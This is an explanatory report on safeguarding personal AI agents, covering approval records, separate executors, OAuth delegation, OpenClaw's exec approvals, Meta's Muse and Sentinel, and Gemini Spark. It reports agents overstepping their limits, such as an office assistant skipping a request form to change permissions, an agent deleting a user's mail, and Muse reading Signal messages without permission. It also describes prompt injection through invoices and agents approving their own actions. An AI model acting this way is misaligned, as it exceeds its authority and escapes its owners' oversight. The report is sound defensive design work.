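In Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), a reporter's screenshot of the app showed only Signal's logo on a white background. Whittaker acknowledges that the protection is partial. Signal can't offer it on Macs, and it doesn't stop an agent from searching stored files. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* notes that third-party agents can still read notifications, which is how Muse got the messages on Android. The protection also doesn't help if the other person in the chat has turned the setting off.

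Meta's defence also has gaps. A user who lets Muse read notifications has not obviously agreed to let it read Signal messages, and the sister had not given any permission. According to Business Today's *Meta's Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages*, Muse's Mac app had earlier read a technology writer's messages after he explicitly denied it permission, which Meta called a bug. But people have always been free to show others the messages they receive, and some will want their agent to read them. Signal allows this by letting users switch off the block.

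Apple has since separated accessibility access on Macs from broader control of the device, although IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that permissions users had already granted remain in force. A policy like Joan's should therefore grant read access one source at a time. A permission for the whole screen or every notification also covers apps she never thought about, including any she installs later. Accessibility control also lets software click and type, so it isn't read-only.

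### Should a personal agent do more than read?

Some people would limit agents to read-only access everywhere, including at the desk. An essay published by O'Reilly argues that personal AI should mainly observe and advise, because a person can ignore a bad suggestion but has to deal with the consequences of a bad email to a client. Its example is a system built by Šimon Podhajský that reads across a person's accounts and writes only to its own notes. The system might point out that someone never touches a project they call a priority. The essay also argues that an agent that edits the accounts it watches spoils its own evidence, because it ends up studying its own work along with its owner's.

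Comparing potential harms works for honest mistakes, but a read-only agent with a web browser can leak a customer list, and the leak can't be undone. Read-only access is low-risk only where the agent has no way to send data out.

An agent limited to advice can still do many tasks, but the ones it loses are largely the chores people would most like to be rid of. Google's help page for Gemini Spark opens with three example tasks: decluttering an inbox, preparing a news digest and researching a topic. A read-only agent could do the last two. It could also summarize newsletters, but it couldn't archive them or unsubscribe. Nor could it book travel or reschedule a meeting, both of which Google offers elsewhere on the page.

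## Propose-first: from a prepared action to an approved one

A read-only agent can tell Joan which bills are due, but she still has to pay them. In propose-first mode, the agent prepares the payment and a separate program makes it once she approves. Her approval protects her only if it covers that exact payment and nobody else could have given it.

### The proposal record

On Tuesday morning, Joan texts her agent from the train to deal with the $640 invoice from her glass supplier. The agent can read her mail and orders, but its only tool for writing data can do nothing except add a record to a queue on the shop computer.

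| Field | Content | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal number | 0417 | Queue software |
| Requested from | Joan's phone chat, Tuesday, 8:12 am | Queue software |
| Action | Bank payment | Agent |
| Target | Glass supplier, account ending 4471 | Agent |
| Present state | No payment yet for invoice 2207; no later message in its email thread; saved account for this supplier ends 4471 | Queue software |
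| Exact change | Send $640.00 on Thursday, reference 2207 | Agent |
| Reason | "Amount matches order 118. Due Friday." | Agent |
| Risk class | High-impact | Queue software, from a fixed list |
| Expires | Thursday, 6 pm | Queue software |

The model fills in the target, the amount and the reason after reading a document that a stranger may have written, so any of them could be wrong. Ordinary software, rather than the model, therefore looks up the present state. If hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to enter an account ending 9902, the record will contain both 9902 and the saved 4471, and Joan's screen can highlight the mismatch. If the model had supplied both numbers, the hidden text could have made them match.

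The reason is there only to help Joan decide. The program that makes the payment ignores it.

A proposal to reply to a landlord would have the same fields. The target is the landlord's address and the email thread, the present state is the latest message in that thread, and the exact change is the full text of the reply with any attachments. A summary of the reply isn't enough, because Joan would be approving words she hadn't read.

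The record then waits until Joan approves it, rejects it or lets it expire. Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, recommends also letting users edit the plan or take over the task. An edit should cancel the old record and create a new one, so Joan approves the version that will run.

### A separate program with its own login

Once Joan approves, a program called the executor reads the record and makes the payment. It uses a login the agent has never had.

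Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* shows why the login matters. Vivek Vuppala, the product manager who wrote it, was testing an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

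In the design Vuppala recommends, a separate service holds the credential for changing permissions. After approval, it takes the account, the dashboard and the access level from the stored record and ignores anything the agent has written since. It also checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. The agent then tests whether the employee can open the dashboard, since a missing licence can block access even after a successful change. Joan's agent should likewise report a payment as made only when the bank confirms it.

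Some systems pause the agent instead of using a separate executor. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM agent that works by writing code. Before the code runs, other software scans it for calls to sensitive tools and waits for a person to confirm them. In the paper's demonstration, a reworded request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the approval step holds the code for confirmation.

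Scanning the code is better than trusting the agent's description of it. But the agent itself continues the run after approval, so a sensitive call that the scan missed could still use whatever access the agent has. With a separate executor, the same call would fail because the agent would have no login. The IBM evidence is also a single scripted case. The paper's benchmarks measure how many tasks the agent completes with the full set of policies, not how many harmful actions the approval step stops.

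### What an approval covers

Joan's approval should cover one payment with every detail fixed. Software can enforce this with a hash, a short string computed from a document. Changing even one character of the document changes the hash. The approval contains the hash of the record Joan saw, and the executor computes it again before paying to check that the record hasn't changed. Two programs may write the same record with its fields in a different order, which would produce different hashes. UCP, a protocol for online shopping by agents, therefore requires one standard form.

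AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies the method to purchases. The shop signs the final basket, and the user's approval contains a hash of that signed basket. The shop checks that the hash matches the basket, so an agent can't change the goods or the price after the user has agreed.

Payment law had this principle before personal agents existed. A European rule titled *Dynamic linking* covers payments that require strong customer authentication. The payer must know the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code.

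An approval should also work only once and expire if unused. Joan agreed based on what was true on Tuesday, and the longer the payment waits, the more likely something has changed.

Suppose the supplier emails a corrected invoice for $604 on Wednesday. The record still lists $640 and its hash still matches, but the payment is now wrong. The executor therefore has to check the current state against the record again. It finds a later message in the invoice's thread, so the approval lapses and the agent has to prepare a new proposal.

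Someone has to decide in advance which changes cancel an approval. A new message in the thread or a different saved account number should cancel it. Joan's bank balance changes every day, so if it were part of the comparison, almost no approval would still be valid on Thursday. Before deleting a file, the executor can check its hash and leave the file in place if someone has edited it since the approval.

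The target can still change between this last check and the action. Some services guard against this by accepting an edit only if the item's version number still matches the one the program expected.

*Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security* (Das, 2026) proposes an architecture for outside AI assistants on iPhones, built around a final check before an action is carried out. An assistant's request can't trigger an action by itself. Protected parts of the device must first issue a short-lived permission for one exact action. The component that sends the message or money then independently determines what is about to happen and compares it with the permission, so approval to pay one person 40 can't be used to pay another 400. If any check fails or can't run, the action is blocked.

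Das also points out that the guarantee fails if any other route leads to the same result. The terminal was such a route in Summer Yue's case. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It is not a standard and expires in February 2027.

### Retrying without paying twice

On Thursday the executor sends the payment, and the connection drops before the bank responds. The money may or may not have left the account. If the executor tries again, Joan could pay twice, for a total of $1,280. If it gives up, the supplier could get nothing.

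The usual solution is to send the proposal number with every attempt as an idempotency key. When the bank first receives number 0417, it makes the payment and stores the result. If 0417 arrives again with the same details, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. If it arrives with different details, the bank refuses the request.

The access system in the Biometric Update article works the same way, and Vuppala describes a simple test for it. The tester simulates a timeout after the system has saved a request but before the agent receives the tracking number. The agent then resends the identical request. The system passes if it contains exactly one request and the second attempt returns the original tracking number.

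The executor should mark the approval as taken before its first attempt. Otherwise two copies of the program could start together and both find the approval unused.

Some banks may not accept such a number. The executor then has to search the account history for reference 2207 before trying again, but a recent payment may not appear there yet. If the executor can't tell whether the first attempt worked, it should stop and ask Joan.

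The agent can cause a double payment too. If it finds no confirmation, it might write a second proposal, number 0418, for the same invoice. The bank has never seen that number, so it would pay again. The queue should refuse another proposal for invoice 2207 until the outcome of the first is known. Similarly, under AP2, an agent making unattended purchases may not present another open authorization until it has a receipt showing that the previous one failed.

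### The approval channel

A chat message from the agent is a poor approval prompt. An injected invoice could lead the model to write "OK to pay the glass supplier $640 as usual?" when the record contains a stranger's account number. Joan's "yes" would also go back to the model as text, and the model's interpretation would determine what she had agreed to.

Fixed software should instead build the prompt from the record, send it directly to Joan and receive her answer. AP2 requires this for purchases. It calls the approval screen a "Trusted Surface", and no language model may handle the screen's processing or its messages. However, AP2 lets one company fill several or all of the roles. If the company that runs the shopping agent also runs the approval screen, users have to rely on it to keep the two separate.

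A template can produce a readable prompt without a model by putting values from the record into a fixed sentence. For example, it can produce "Cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco", which Yocco contrasts with a function name followed by a booking code. Yocco considers a preview essential for any action that is irreversible, involves a financial transaction or shares information with others, which is close to the high-impact class used here.

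The agent must also be unable to approve its own actions. As Biometric Update writes, "If the agent can click its own approve button, the record means nothing." On Joan's shop computer, an agent that controls the screen can click anything she can, including that button. If its browser is signed in to her chat account, it can also reply "yes" as her. The approve button should therefore be on another device or behind a check that the agent can't complete.

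*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a way to ask the user for approval without going through the agent. The program that needs approval contacts the user's identity provider, the service that handles her sign-in. The provider returns a request number to the program and asks the user on her own device, often a smartphone. She confirms her identity there and agrees or refuses. If she agrees, the program receives an access token. Otherwise it learns only that the request is pending, denied or expired.

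The request can include a short message, such as a code, that appears both on the user's device and where the request began. She can then see that the prompt belongs to something she started. The specification also has an optional secret code that a program must supply before the provider will prompt the user. This protects her from strangers' requests, but it protects her less from a faulty agent, which could store and reuse the code.

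### Proof that a person approved

Biometric Update suggests that a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, while riskier ones need something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check. A passkey is a secret key held on a phone or a small hardware device. When the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN, the device uses it to sign a one-time challenge from the website.

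The signature proves that somebody unlocked the key, but not what that person agreed to. Passkeys use a web standard called WebAuthn, and W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* notes that WebAuthn has no set way to display payment details. A bank could put the details in the challenge, but the challenge is meant to stop attackers from reusing old signatures, and every bank would need its own format. The specification therefore defines a separate, common format for payment details.

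Hardware makers are working on the same problem. Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* reports that new software for a widely used security key includes a developer preview feature that lets the key sign actions other than logins. For example, a company could require an employee to tap the key before an automated process changes a live database. *Code and connections*, from the key's manufacturer, Yubico, describes a hackathon where developers had the key sign a hash of the payee, amount, action and a one-time number. Changing a single byte after the approval made the signature check fail.

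That protects the payment after the tap, but a YubiKey has no screen, so an attacker who controlled the shop computer could show Joan one payment while the key signed another. A phone that displays the details itself is safer in this respect, because the agent on the computer can't alter what the phone shows.

According to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, there is no consistent way to verify what a user intended an agent to do. The alliance, which promotes passkeys, is now working on standards for agents. Kaushik, its chief technology officer, says it will build on AP2, which Google contributed, and on Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard format for signed evidence of what a user approved.

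### Letting the bank enforce the approval

If the executor's login gives it full access to the bank account, a fault could still cause it to send any payment. Two OAuth extensions let the bank enforce the limits too. Both are IETF Proposed Standards and have been through public review.

The scopes described earlier grant broad kinds of access, such as reading mail. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field called authorization_details that can describe a single action. Joan's payment might look like this:

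```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "640.00" },
  "creditorName": "Glass supplier",
  "creditorAccount": { "number": "ending 4471" },
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 2207"
}
```

The bank's authorization server shows Joan these details and asks for her consent. If she consents, the server issues a token linked to the details, and the bank's payment server checks the actual payment against the token. The authorization server must reject a request that contains an unknown type or field or lacks a required field. The details can also go into the kind of request that Fernandez and colleagues define, so the bank could ask for Joan's consent on her phone.

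The details often pass through the user's browser on the way to the bank, and something there could alter them. If that is a concern, the program has to sign the request or send it to the bank directly. Each service also defines its own types of request, and there is no standard way to tell whether one request is broader than another. An executor that isn't sure whether an earlier approval covers a new payment should therefore ask again. The token in the specification's example lasts an hour, so the bank also has to make sure the token can be used to pay only one invoice.

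*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the executor uses a token that identifies only Joan, so the bank can't tell the executor from Joan. Under delegation, the executor presents one token that identifies Joan and another that identifies itself. It receives a new token that names Joan as the customer and the executor as the party acting for her. The bank can then accept a payment from the executor and refuse the same payment from the agent.

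Joan's token can also state in advance who may act for her. The token issued in exchange can have narrower rights and expire quickly, after a minute in one of the specification's examples. But the exchange doesn't use up the original token, and cancelling the original doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. Enforcing single use again depends on the bank's own records.

The specification leaves deployers to set the rules about whom to trust. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, another individual draft, that OAuth still lacks a consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organizations. If a bank supports neither extension, Joan can limit the damage by giving the executor a separate account with only enough money for a few weeks' bills.

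### Approving from a phone

Google's *Download Gemini for desktop* says users can run chores in the background and "approve every action with one tap." If Joan's phone had the same button, she could send the $640 with one tap on the train. That would make her phone an execution surface, even if the agent's phone chat is officially limited to proposals. The policy keeps high-impact actions at the shop computer, so approving one by phone would be an exception.

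Approving a prepared action by phone is a smaller exception than letting the phone command a desktop agent directly, because the action is already fixed and the agent can't approve it. But the phone provides less protection here than in the cases Fernandez and colleagues designed their system for. In one of their examples, a customer authorizes a payment at a shop's till with a smartphone. The customer can see the goods, and the till is a separate device. Joan requests and approves the payment on the same phone, so she learns little from seeing a matching code in two places, and anyone holding the unlocked phone controls both steps.

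Screen size is the simplest limit to enforce on phone approvals. A payment fits on the screen in five lines, but a list of 40 folders to delete runs past the bottom, where Joan could miss one she still needs. If the full record doesn't fit on one screen, the phone should let her reject it or save it to review at her desk, but not approve it.

She can also check less on the train. At the shop she can open the order, look at the delivery note and ring the supplier on a number she already has. On the train she has only the record on her phone, part of which the agent wrote. That is enough to approve a payment to a familiar supplier whose account number hasn't changed, but not when the account number is new, because a fraudulent invoice would lead to the same proposal.

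A thief with Joan's unlocked phone could ask the agent for a payment and then approve it. Requiring a fingerprint for each approval would stop someone who had just snatched the phone. But many phones accept the PIN in place of a fingerprint, so a thief who had watched her type it could get past this check. A daily limit on payments approved by phone would cap the loss. If new payees also needed approval at the desk, the thief could pay only Joan's existing suppliers.

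Approval by phone is reasonable when the whole record fits on the screen, Joan can judge it without other documents, and she could bear the loss if it were wrong. Payments should also need a passkey and go only to payees she has already approved at the desk. Other high-impact actions should wait until she is at the desk.

| Proposal | Where Joan decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the glass supplier $640 at the saved account | Phone, with passkey | Known payee and a limited loss |
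| Move a meeting with three guests to 3 pm | Phone | Short, and a mistake costs little |
| Pay the same supplier at a new account number | Desk | She has to check the number with the supplier |
| Reply to the landlord accepting a new lease | Desk | She has to read the lease |
| Permanently delete 40 job folders | Desk | The list is long and she can't restore them |
| Raise the limit for phone approvals | Desk | A thief could use the phone to raise it |

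People who see many prompts tend to approve them by habit, especially since it's easy to do on a phone. Delaying an action after approval gives them another chance to catch a mistake. Joan's invoice isn't due until Friday, so a payment she approves on Tuesday can wait until Thursday, and she can cancel it from either device until then. Yocco recommends showing users how long they have to undo an action before it becomes permanent. Joan can reject or cancel a proposal without using a passkey or being at her desk, since the worst result is usually a late payment.

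## Running high-impact actions on the user's own machine, and the cloud alternative

Joan can approve a $640 payment to a known supplier from the train, but she has to be back at the shop computer to accept a lease or delete 40 job folders. Because waiting is inconvenient, the shop computer should offer her something that a phone or a cloud service can't. The policy uses "local" to mean four protections: a person who is present, a full view of the action, rules that a remote caller can't edit, and credentials that stay on the device, which is the only one that strictly requires her own machine.

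### What "local" is meant to provide

When Joan is at her desk, she can watch the agent work and stop it. A stranger who has taken over her chat account wouldn't be at the desk, so her presence is also some evidence that the command is hers. But she could sit at the same desk and watch an agent fill in a form on a cloud machine, and an agent on the shop computer can run while she is out. Proving that she is there takes a signal that neither a remote caller nor the agent can produce, such as a tap on a security key, and a cloud service can require that tap too.

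A full view needs a decent screen and the relevant documents. At the desk, Joan can read all 40 folder names and open the ones she isn't sure about. A cloud agent could show her the same list on the same screen. The shop computer has an advantage only when the documents are only on its disk, such as folders she has never copied elsewhere.

Rules need to be out of reach of whoever they restrain, and storing them on the user's own machine doesn't guarantee that. If Joan's $700 monthly limit for her glass supplier is in a file on the shop computer that the phone chat can't write to, a thief with her phone can't raise it, but the agent still might if it runs under her user account. A cloud provider could prevent both from raising it by requiring a passkey for every change.

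If Joan's bank login exists only on the shop computer, a break-in at the agent's vendor can't expose it. But an agent running on that computer can easily reach a password saved in the browser, so the executor that makes Joan's payments still needs a login of its own.

Where the model runs is a separate choice. Meta offers Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) built for local agents. Running such a model in the shop would keep Joan's mail out of a vendor's data centre, but it wouldn't change what the agent could delete.

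### OpenClaw's checks on a command

OpenClaw is a useful test of the local design because it enforces its rules on the machine where a command would run. It can run commands in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, or directly on a computer, which it calls a host. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the checks for host commands. Suppose Joan texts the agent from the train to delete a folder of old scans, and the agent asks to run a delete command on the shop computer.

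OpenClaw first applies the policy, which has three settings. "Deny" blocks every command, "allowlist" permits only commands on a list, and "full" permits commands whether or not they are listed.

Each agent has its own allowlist. An entry can specify a program, one particular copy of it, or a program with particular arguments. Restricting arguments matters because some programs can do almost anything. An entry for `python3` alone lets the agent run any Python script, while an entry that also requires the argument `safe.py` limits it to that script. The restriction only helps if the agent can't rewrite `safe.py`. If the allowlist has both entries, the broad one still lets the agent run any script. When the agent joins several commands in one line, each command must match an entry.

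Joan can turn prompts off, get them only for commands that aren't on the list, or get them for every command. When prompted, she can allow the command once or refuse it, and sometimes she can choose to always allow it. "Always allow" covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder, and OpenClaw ignores it if she has asked for a prompt every time.

After she approves, OpenClaw checks that the command is still the one she saw. It compares the folder, arguments and program with the approved ones and, where it can, the script file too. If anything has changed, the command doesn't run. If OpenClaw can't identify the one file that a script command depends on, approval isn't enough for the command to run. This resembles the hash on Joan's payment record, but OpenClaw calls the file check best-effort because a script can load other code that the check doesn't examine.

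OpenClaw checks each command against its general configuration and an approvals record on the host, the computer that would run the command. The stricter setting applies. Joan can request from her phone that a task run without prompts, but if the shop computer's record requires a prompt every time, she still gets one. Sessions with full access on the computer that runs the gateway are an exception and can skip the host's check. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the notes for the August 2026 release, only administrators can have full access. That helps in an office, but it doesn't restrict Joan, because she is the administrator of her own shop.

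The fallback applies when a command needs approval but no approval screen is connected or the prompt times out. OpenClaw can block the command (the default), run it only if it is on the allowlist, or let it go ahead under the existing policy.

The scans are fairly safe when OpenClaw uses the allowlist policy, prompts for unlisted commands and blocks them if the prompt can't reach anyone. The delete command isn't on Joan's list, so OpenClaw sends a prompt. If her phone has no signal and nobody is in the shop, the command doesn't run.

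### What the host checks leave open

If Joan's phone does have a signal, she may be able to answer the prompt on it, because the August release added approval from Android phones, iPhones and the Apple Watch. All the connected devices share one record of the request, and the first valid answer settles it. OpenClaw then enforces that answer in the shop, even if Joan is elsewhere.

The approvals record is also on the shop computer, but an OpenClaw command can change it from another device. OpenClaw treats anyone signed in to the gateway as a trusted operator. According to OpenClaw, approvals reduce accidental commands but don't separate one user from another. To stop her phone from changing the record, Joan would have to let the phone send chat messages without giving it an operator's login.

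OpenClaw also tries to stop an agent from approving its own requests by clicking the approve button. On a Mac, it keeps the approval panel out of the screenshots it takes for the agent, and it blocks clicks and typing through its built-in controls while an approval prompt is waiting. These guards don't cover browser automation or other control software on the same Mac, so OpenClaw advises against combining approval prompts with unrestricted screen control if the user doesn't trust the model.

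These checks apply only to commands on a host. An email that the agent sends through a separate mail tool does not go through them, so it needs its own rule.

### The default without prompts

Joan gets these protections only if she changes the settings, because OpenClaw now runs host commands without asking.

OpenClaw was more cautious at first. An older copy of its documentation has no section on running without prompts, and a command didn't run if its prompt went unanswered. Version 2026.4.2, released in April 2026, set the policy for host commands to "full" and turned prompts off. The release notes call this "YOLO mode" and give no reason for it. They list it among the ordinary changes, but list two changes to the settings for web search and page fetching under "Breaking".

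The fallback changed as well. A copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* from just after the release contradicts itself, giving the default as "deny" in its introduction and "full" in its list of settings. By June, the document had returned to "deny" for anyone who leaves the setting blank.

The current official page lists the defaults as "full" for the policy, "off" for prompts and "deny" for the fallback. The stricter fallback makes little difference because it applies only to unanswered prompts, and a default installation produces hardly any. The page also includes a sample approvals record with the policy set to "deny", which is easy to mistake for the default but only illustrates the format.

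Summer Yue's agent deleted her mail in February, before the April change. Since that change, someone who installs OpenClaw because local seems safer, and doesn't set up a sandbox, gets an agent that can run commands unsupervised. The command `openclaw exec-policy preset cautious` restores the allowlist, the prompts for unlisted commands and the blocking fallback. `openclaw approvals get` shows which policy is in force and is worth running after any update.

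### Commanding a desktop agent from a phone

Several companies now let users direct an agent on another computer from their phone. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic announced Remote Control for Claude Code, which lets a developer start a session at the computer and continue it from a phone or browser. *Claude Code Remote Control Keeps Your Agent Local* describes the phone as a window onto a session that still has full access to the computer's files and tools. Anthropic's *Claude Code on mobile* explains that the same app also opens sessions on Anthropic's machines, so users have to check which kind of session they have open.

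OpenAI also lets people monitor its coding agent, Codex, from the ChatGPT app, whether Codex is working on a laptop or a remote machine, according to Android Authority's *Google could soon let you control desktop Gemini from your phone*. Users can direct GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, from a phone too. GitHub's *About remote control* explains that a user can answer permission requests from the phone or the terminal, and Copilot CLI acts on the first answer.

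Google has extended the idea from coding to office chores. *Gemini Spark updates* describes a user asking Spark from a phone to find a sales report on a Mac, pull out the total revenue and email it to them. Google's help page now links to instructions for controlling a Mac from another device. Under the policy studied here, the user could ask for the total from the phone and receive it as plain text in the chat. Emailing it is a separate action, which Spark would have to propose first.

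Safeguards in the computer's own software still work when the user is far away. Spark can open only the folders that the user has connected to it, according to Google's *Gemini for macOS*. If it can't back up a file in one of them, it asks before continuing the task, and 9to5Google reports that this setting is on by default. Anthropic says that a rule denying a tool in Claude Code applies in every permission mode, even the one that skips prompts. OpenClaw's host checks also apply to commands sent from a phone. Since the August release, a session can also have its own access level, so Joan could open a read-only session for her phone. A later message can tighten that level but not loosen it. Sessions from before the update keep their old permissions until somebody sets a level for them.

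Safeguards that depend on Joan being at her computer don't work when she's on the train. She can't see an unexpected window open or notice that the agent is in the wrong folder, and she can't run to the computer as Yue did. A stop button on her phone therefore has to send its signal to ordinary software that ends the run, not to the model. The button won't work if her phone loses its connection in a tunnel, so the software could pause a high-impact task whenever it loses contact with the phone, though some chores would then go unfinished.

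A lost connection also leaves her unsure what has already happened. If OpenClaw's August release can't confirm whether a command on another machine succeeded, it reports the result as unknown instead of trying again. The same precaution keeps Joan's executor from paying the glass supplier twice.

Copilot accepts whichever answer arrives first, which is convenient for a developer who moves between a desk and a sofa. Under the same rule, an approval from Joan's phone would carry the same authority as one from her desk. If deleting folders requires her to be in the shop, the enforcement point has to check which device sent the approval and reject any sent from the phone.

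Remote control also requires Joan's computer to be on, and Gemini's Mac app has a setting that keeps the Mac awake for tasks. Her files would then be on a running machine all day, often with nobody in the room.

### Muse and its Sentinel

Meta's Muse runs on Meta's hardware instead of the user's computer. Each user gets a dedicated virtual machine, a software-based computer that is closed off from other people's agents and has a browser the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

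If Joan asks Muse to pay the glass supplier, Muse reads the invoice, opens the supplier's payment page in that browser and fills in the amount. Meta explains in its launch announcement that her passwords and card number go into secure storage, and that Muse can use them without seeing them. This applies even to a password Joan types into Muse's browser herself. For purchases through Link, a payment service from Stripe, Muse gets a card number that works only once. A malicious web page might still trick Muse into misusing a login, but it couldn't make the model print the password.

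The payment, like anything else Muse does, can reach the internet only with the approval of Sentinel, a second agent that runs on the same virtual machine but apart from Muse. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks whether existing policies authorize each outgoing action. According to Axios, Sentinel can allow the action, block it or refer it to the user. Approval requests reach the user without passing through Muse's model, which makes it harder for hidden text in an invoice to change what the user is asked. Muse also records what it has done and what it plans to do.

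Sentinel is a well-placed enforcement point because it sits at the machine's only exit. Every request to the mail server has to pass through it, whether it comes from a mail tool, the browser or the terminal, as Yue's agent's did. Joan would have trouble setting up such complete enforcement on a shop computer that also runs her accounts program and web browser.

The position has drawbacks too. Sentinel has to work out what each outgoing request will do, and on some websites the request that saves a draft looks much like the one that sends it. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, so a model may make some of its decisions, and those can be wrong. An existing permission can also let a bad action through. If Joan has authorized payments to the glass supplier without specifying the account number, her policy may allow a payment to a fraudster who uses the supplier's name.

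The virtual machine isolates only what runs inside it. Muse also has apps for phones and Macs. Reuters' testers had it read Signal messages on those devices, and the cloud machine's isolation did not protect the messages because the app had access to the devices themselves. Anyone who chooses Muse for its isolation should be careful about connecting a computer to it.

Users also have to trust Meta. The company can use what people ask its models unless they opt out, although it says it doesn't share conversations or data from the virtual machine with its advertising systems. At the launch in September, Meta promised a confidential version by the end of 2026 that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it." The ordinary version doesn't offer that guarantee. Encryption would protect Joan's customer list from Meta's staff, but it wouldn't stop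 Muse from emailing the list to the wrong person.

### Gemini Spark's two browsers

Gemini Spark can use the Chrome browser on the user's own computer or a remote browser in Google's cloud, and the two expose different things.

In local Chrome, Spark can use every site the user is signed in to, according to Google. With permission, it can also sign in to other sites with passwords saved in Chrome. For Joan, these sites might include the bank, the supplier and her personal shopping accounts, even if the task involves only one of them. Google says Spark browses only sites relevant to the task, which helps if that restriction holds.

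The remote browser starts signed out of all Joan's accounts. When a website requires a login, the task stops until she takes over, signs in and hands control back. The pause gives her a chance to keep Spark out of her bank account. But because the browser keeps its cookies, the next task may not stop at that site. If she signs in for one task, she should delete the browser's data afterwards.

Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark connects to it on a device. Spark then asks before each task that involves browsing, and the user can review the proposed plan and sites. It is also designed to ask before it sends a message, makes a purchase, changes the user's data or submits a form. It may ask the user to take control of the browser to enter passwords and payment details. Because the user can take control at any time, this is supervised execution in this report's sense, even when the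 browser runs in a data centre.

Switching between the browsers creates a problem for the policy. If Joan starts a task in Chrome on the shop computer and then shuts the computer down, Spark may finish it in the remote browser, though she might reasonably think she has stopped the agent. The Stop button in Chrome's side panel stops only the browsing. Gemini then tries to work out how to continue and may use the remote browser or another tool. To cancel the whole task, she has to press Stop in Spark's own text box.

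A rule that lets high-impact actions run only on Joan's machine would therefore have to tie the task to that machine. If the machine becomes unavailable, the task should wait. Research on picture glass can safely continue elsewhere, but a high-impact task that moved to another machine could start under her supervision and finish with nobody watching.

Google calls active supervision by the user the most important protection, even with its cloud safeguards in place. It warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action, and it advises against scheduling sensitive tasks. Google's position is close to the policy's view of high-impact actions, even though its agent is built to keep working while the user is away.

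### Which machine is safer

An agent on an ordinary computer can reach a lot that is unrelated to its task. If it runs under Joan's account without a sandbox, it can read her tax returns, her saved keys and the folders of every past job. A wrong delete command could destroy any of them. On a cloud machine, the same command would delete only that machine's files, unless she has connected the shop's disk.

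That advantage disappears once the agent acts on an online account, such as Joan's mail, calendar or bank. Spark runs in a data centre but can still delete files in Google Drive. The companies that provide the accounts may also object to agents, whether they run locally or in the cloud. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use agents, according to Axios.

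| What happens | Agent on the shop computer | Agent on a cloud machine |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes the wrong folder | The shop's own files may be gone | The shop's files survive unless Joan connected them |
| It pays a fraudulent invoice | The money leaves the account | The money leaves the account |
| Joan switches off the shop computer | The agent stops | The agent may continue |
| Somebody steals the shop computer | The thief may get the agent's files and logins | The thief may get a signed-in session, which Joan can try to end from elsewhere |
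| Somebody breaks into the vendor's systems | Logins kept in the shop are safe, but text sent to the vendor's model may not be | Stored logins and data may be exposed |

Joan can also get some of the cloud's containment without using it. Docker, which makes tools for running software in isolation, describes a sandbox for agents on the user's own computer. The agent works in a virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. It has direct access only to the project folder the user chooses to share, not to the computer's other files. The agent can also have the computer sign things with the user's login keys for other machines, without seeing the keys.

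Two gaps remain. An agent that can't copy a key may still use it to log in somewhere, so hiding a credential limits theft more than misuse. A wrong deletion can also affect the original files if the agent works on a shared folder itself rather than a copy. Joan could sensibly start with a copy of one job folder and compare the result with the original before replacing anything.

Whether to trust the provider is harder to settle. A cloud provider can read more of Joan's personal information, can change the agent's rules, and is a bigger target for attackers than one picture-framing shop. But it also has security staff, while Joan sometimes forgets to update her shop computer. For many people, a well-run cloud machine is probably safer than an unsandboxed agent on the family laptop, and OpenClaw's current defaults strengthen that case. These arguments are based on how the systems work, because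 the vendors' descriptions don't include failure rates to compare.

The policy is therefore right to want Joan present for high-impact actions but too strict in requiring that they all run on her machine. That requirement makes sense for files that exist only there, for logins that give full access and can't be limited, and for anything she doesn't want a provider to hold. A payment or a calendar change could run as safely in the cloud if she approves the exact action where she can check it properly and a separate component enforces her decision. She would delete old job folders at the shop computer, with the agent confined to a sandbox. The lease reply could go out from a cloud service after she has read the lease at her desk.

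## How reliably people, agents and automatic reviewers stop bad actions

When Joan approves a payment, software can make sure that exactly that payment goes out, but not that she noticed a wrong account number. The policy relies on her judgement for every high-impact action. That makes sense only if people catch bad actions fairly often, or at least more often than an automatic reviewer or the agent itself would.

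### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They used the coding agent in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the prompt's text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

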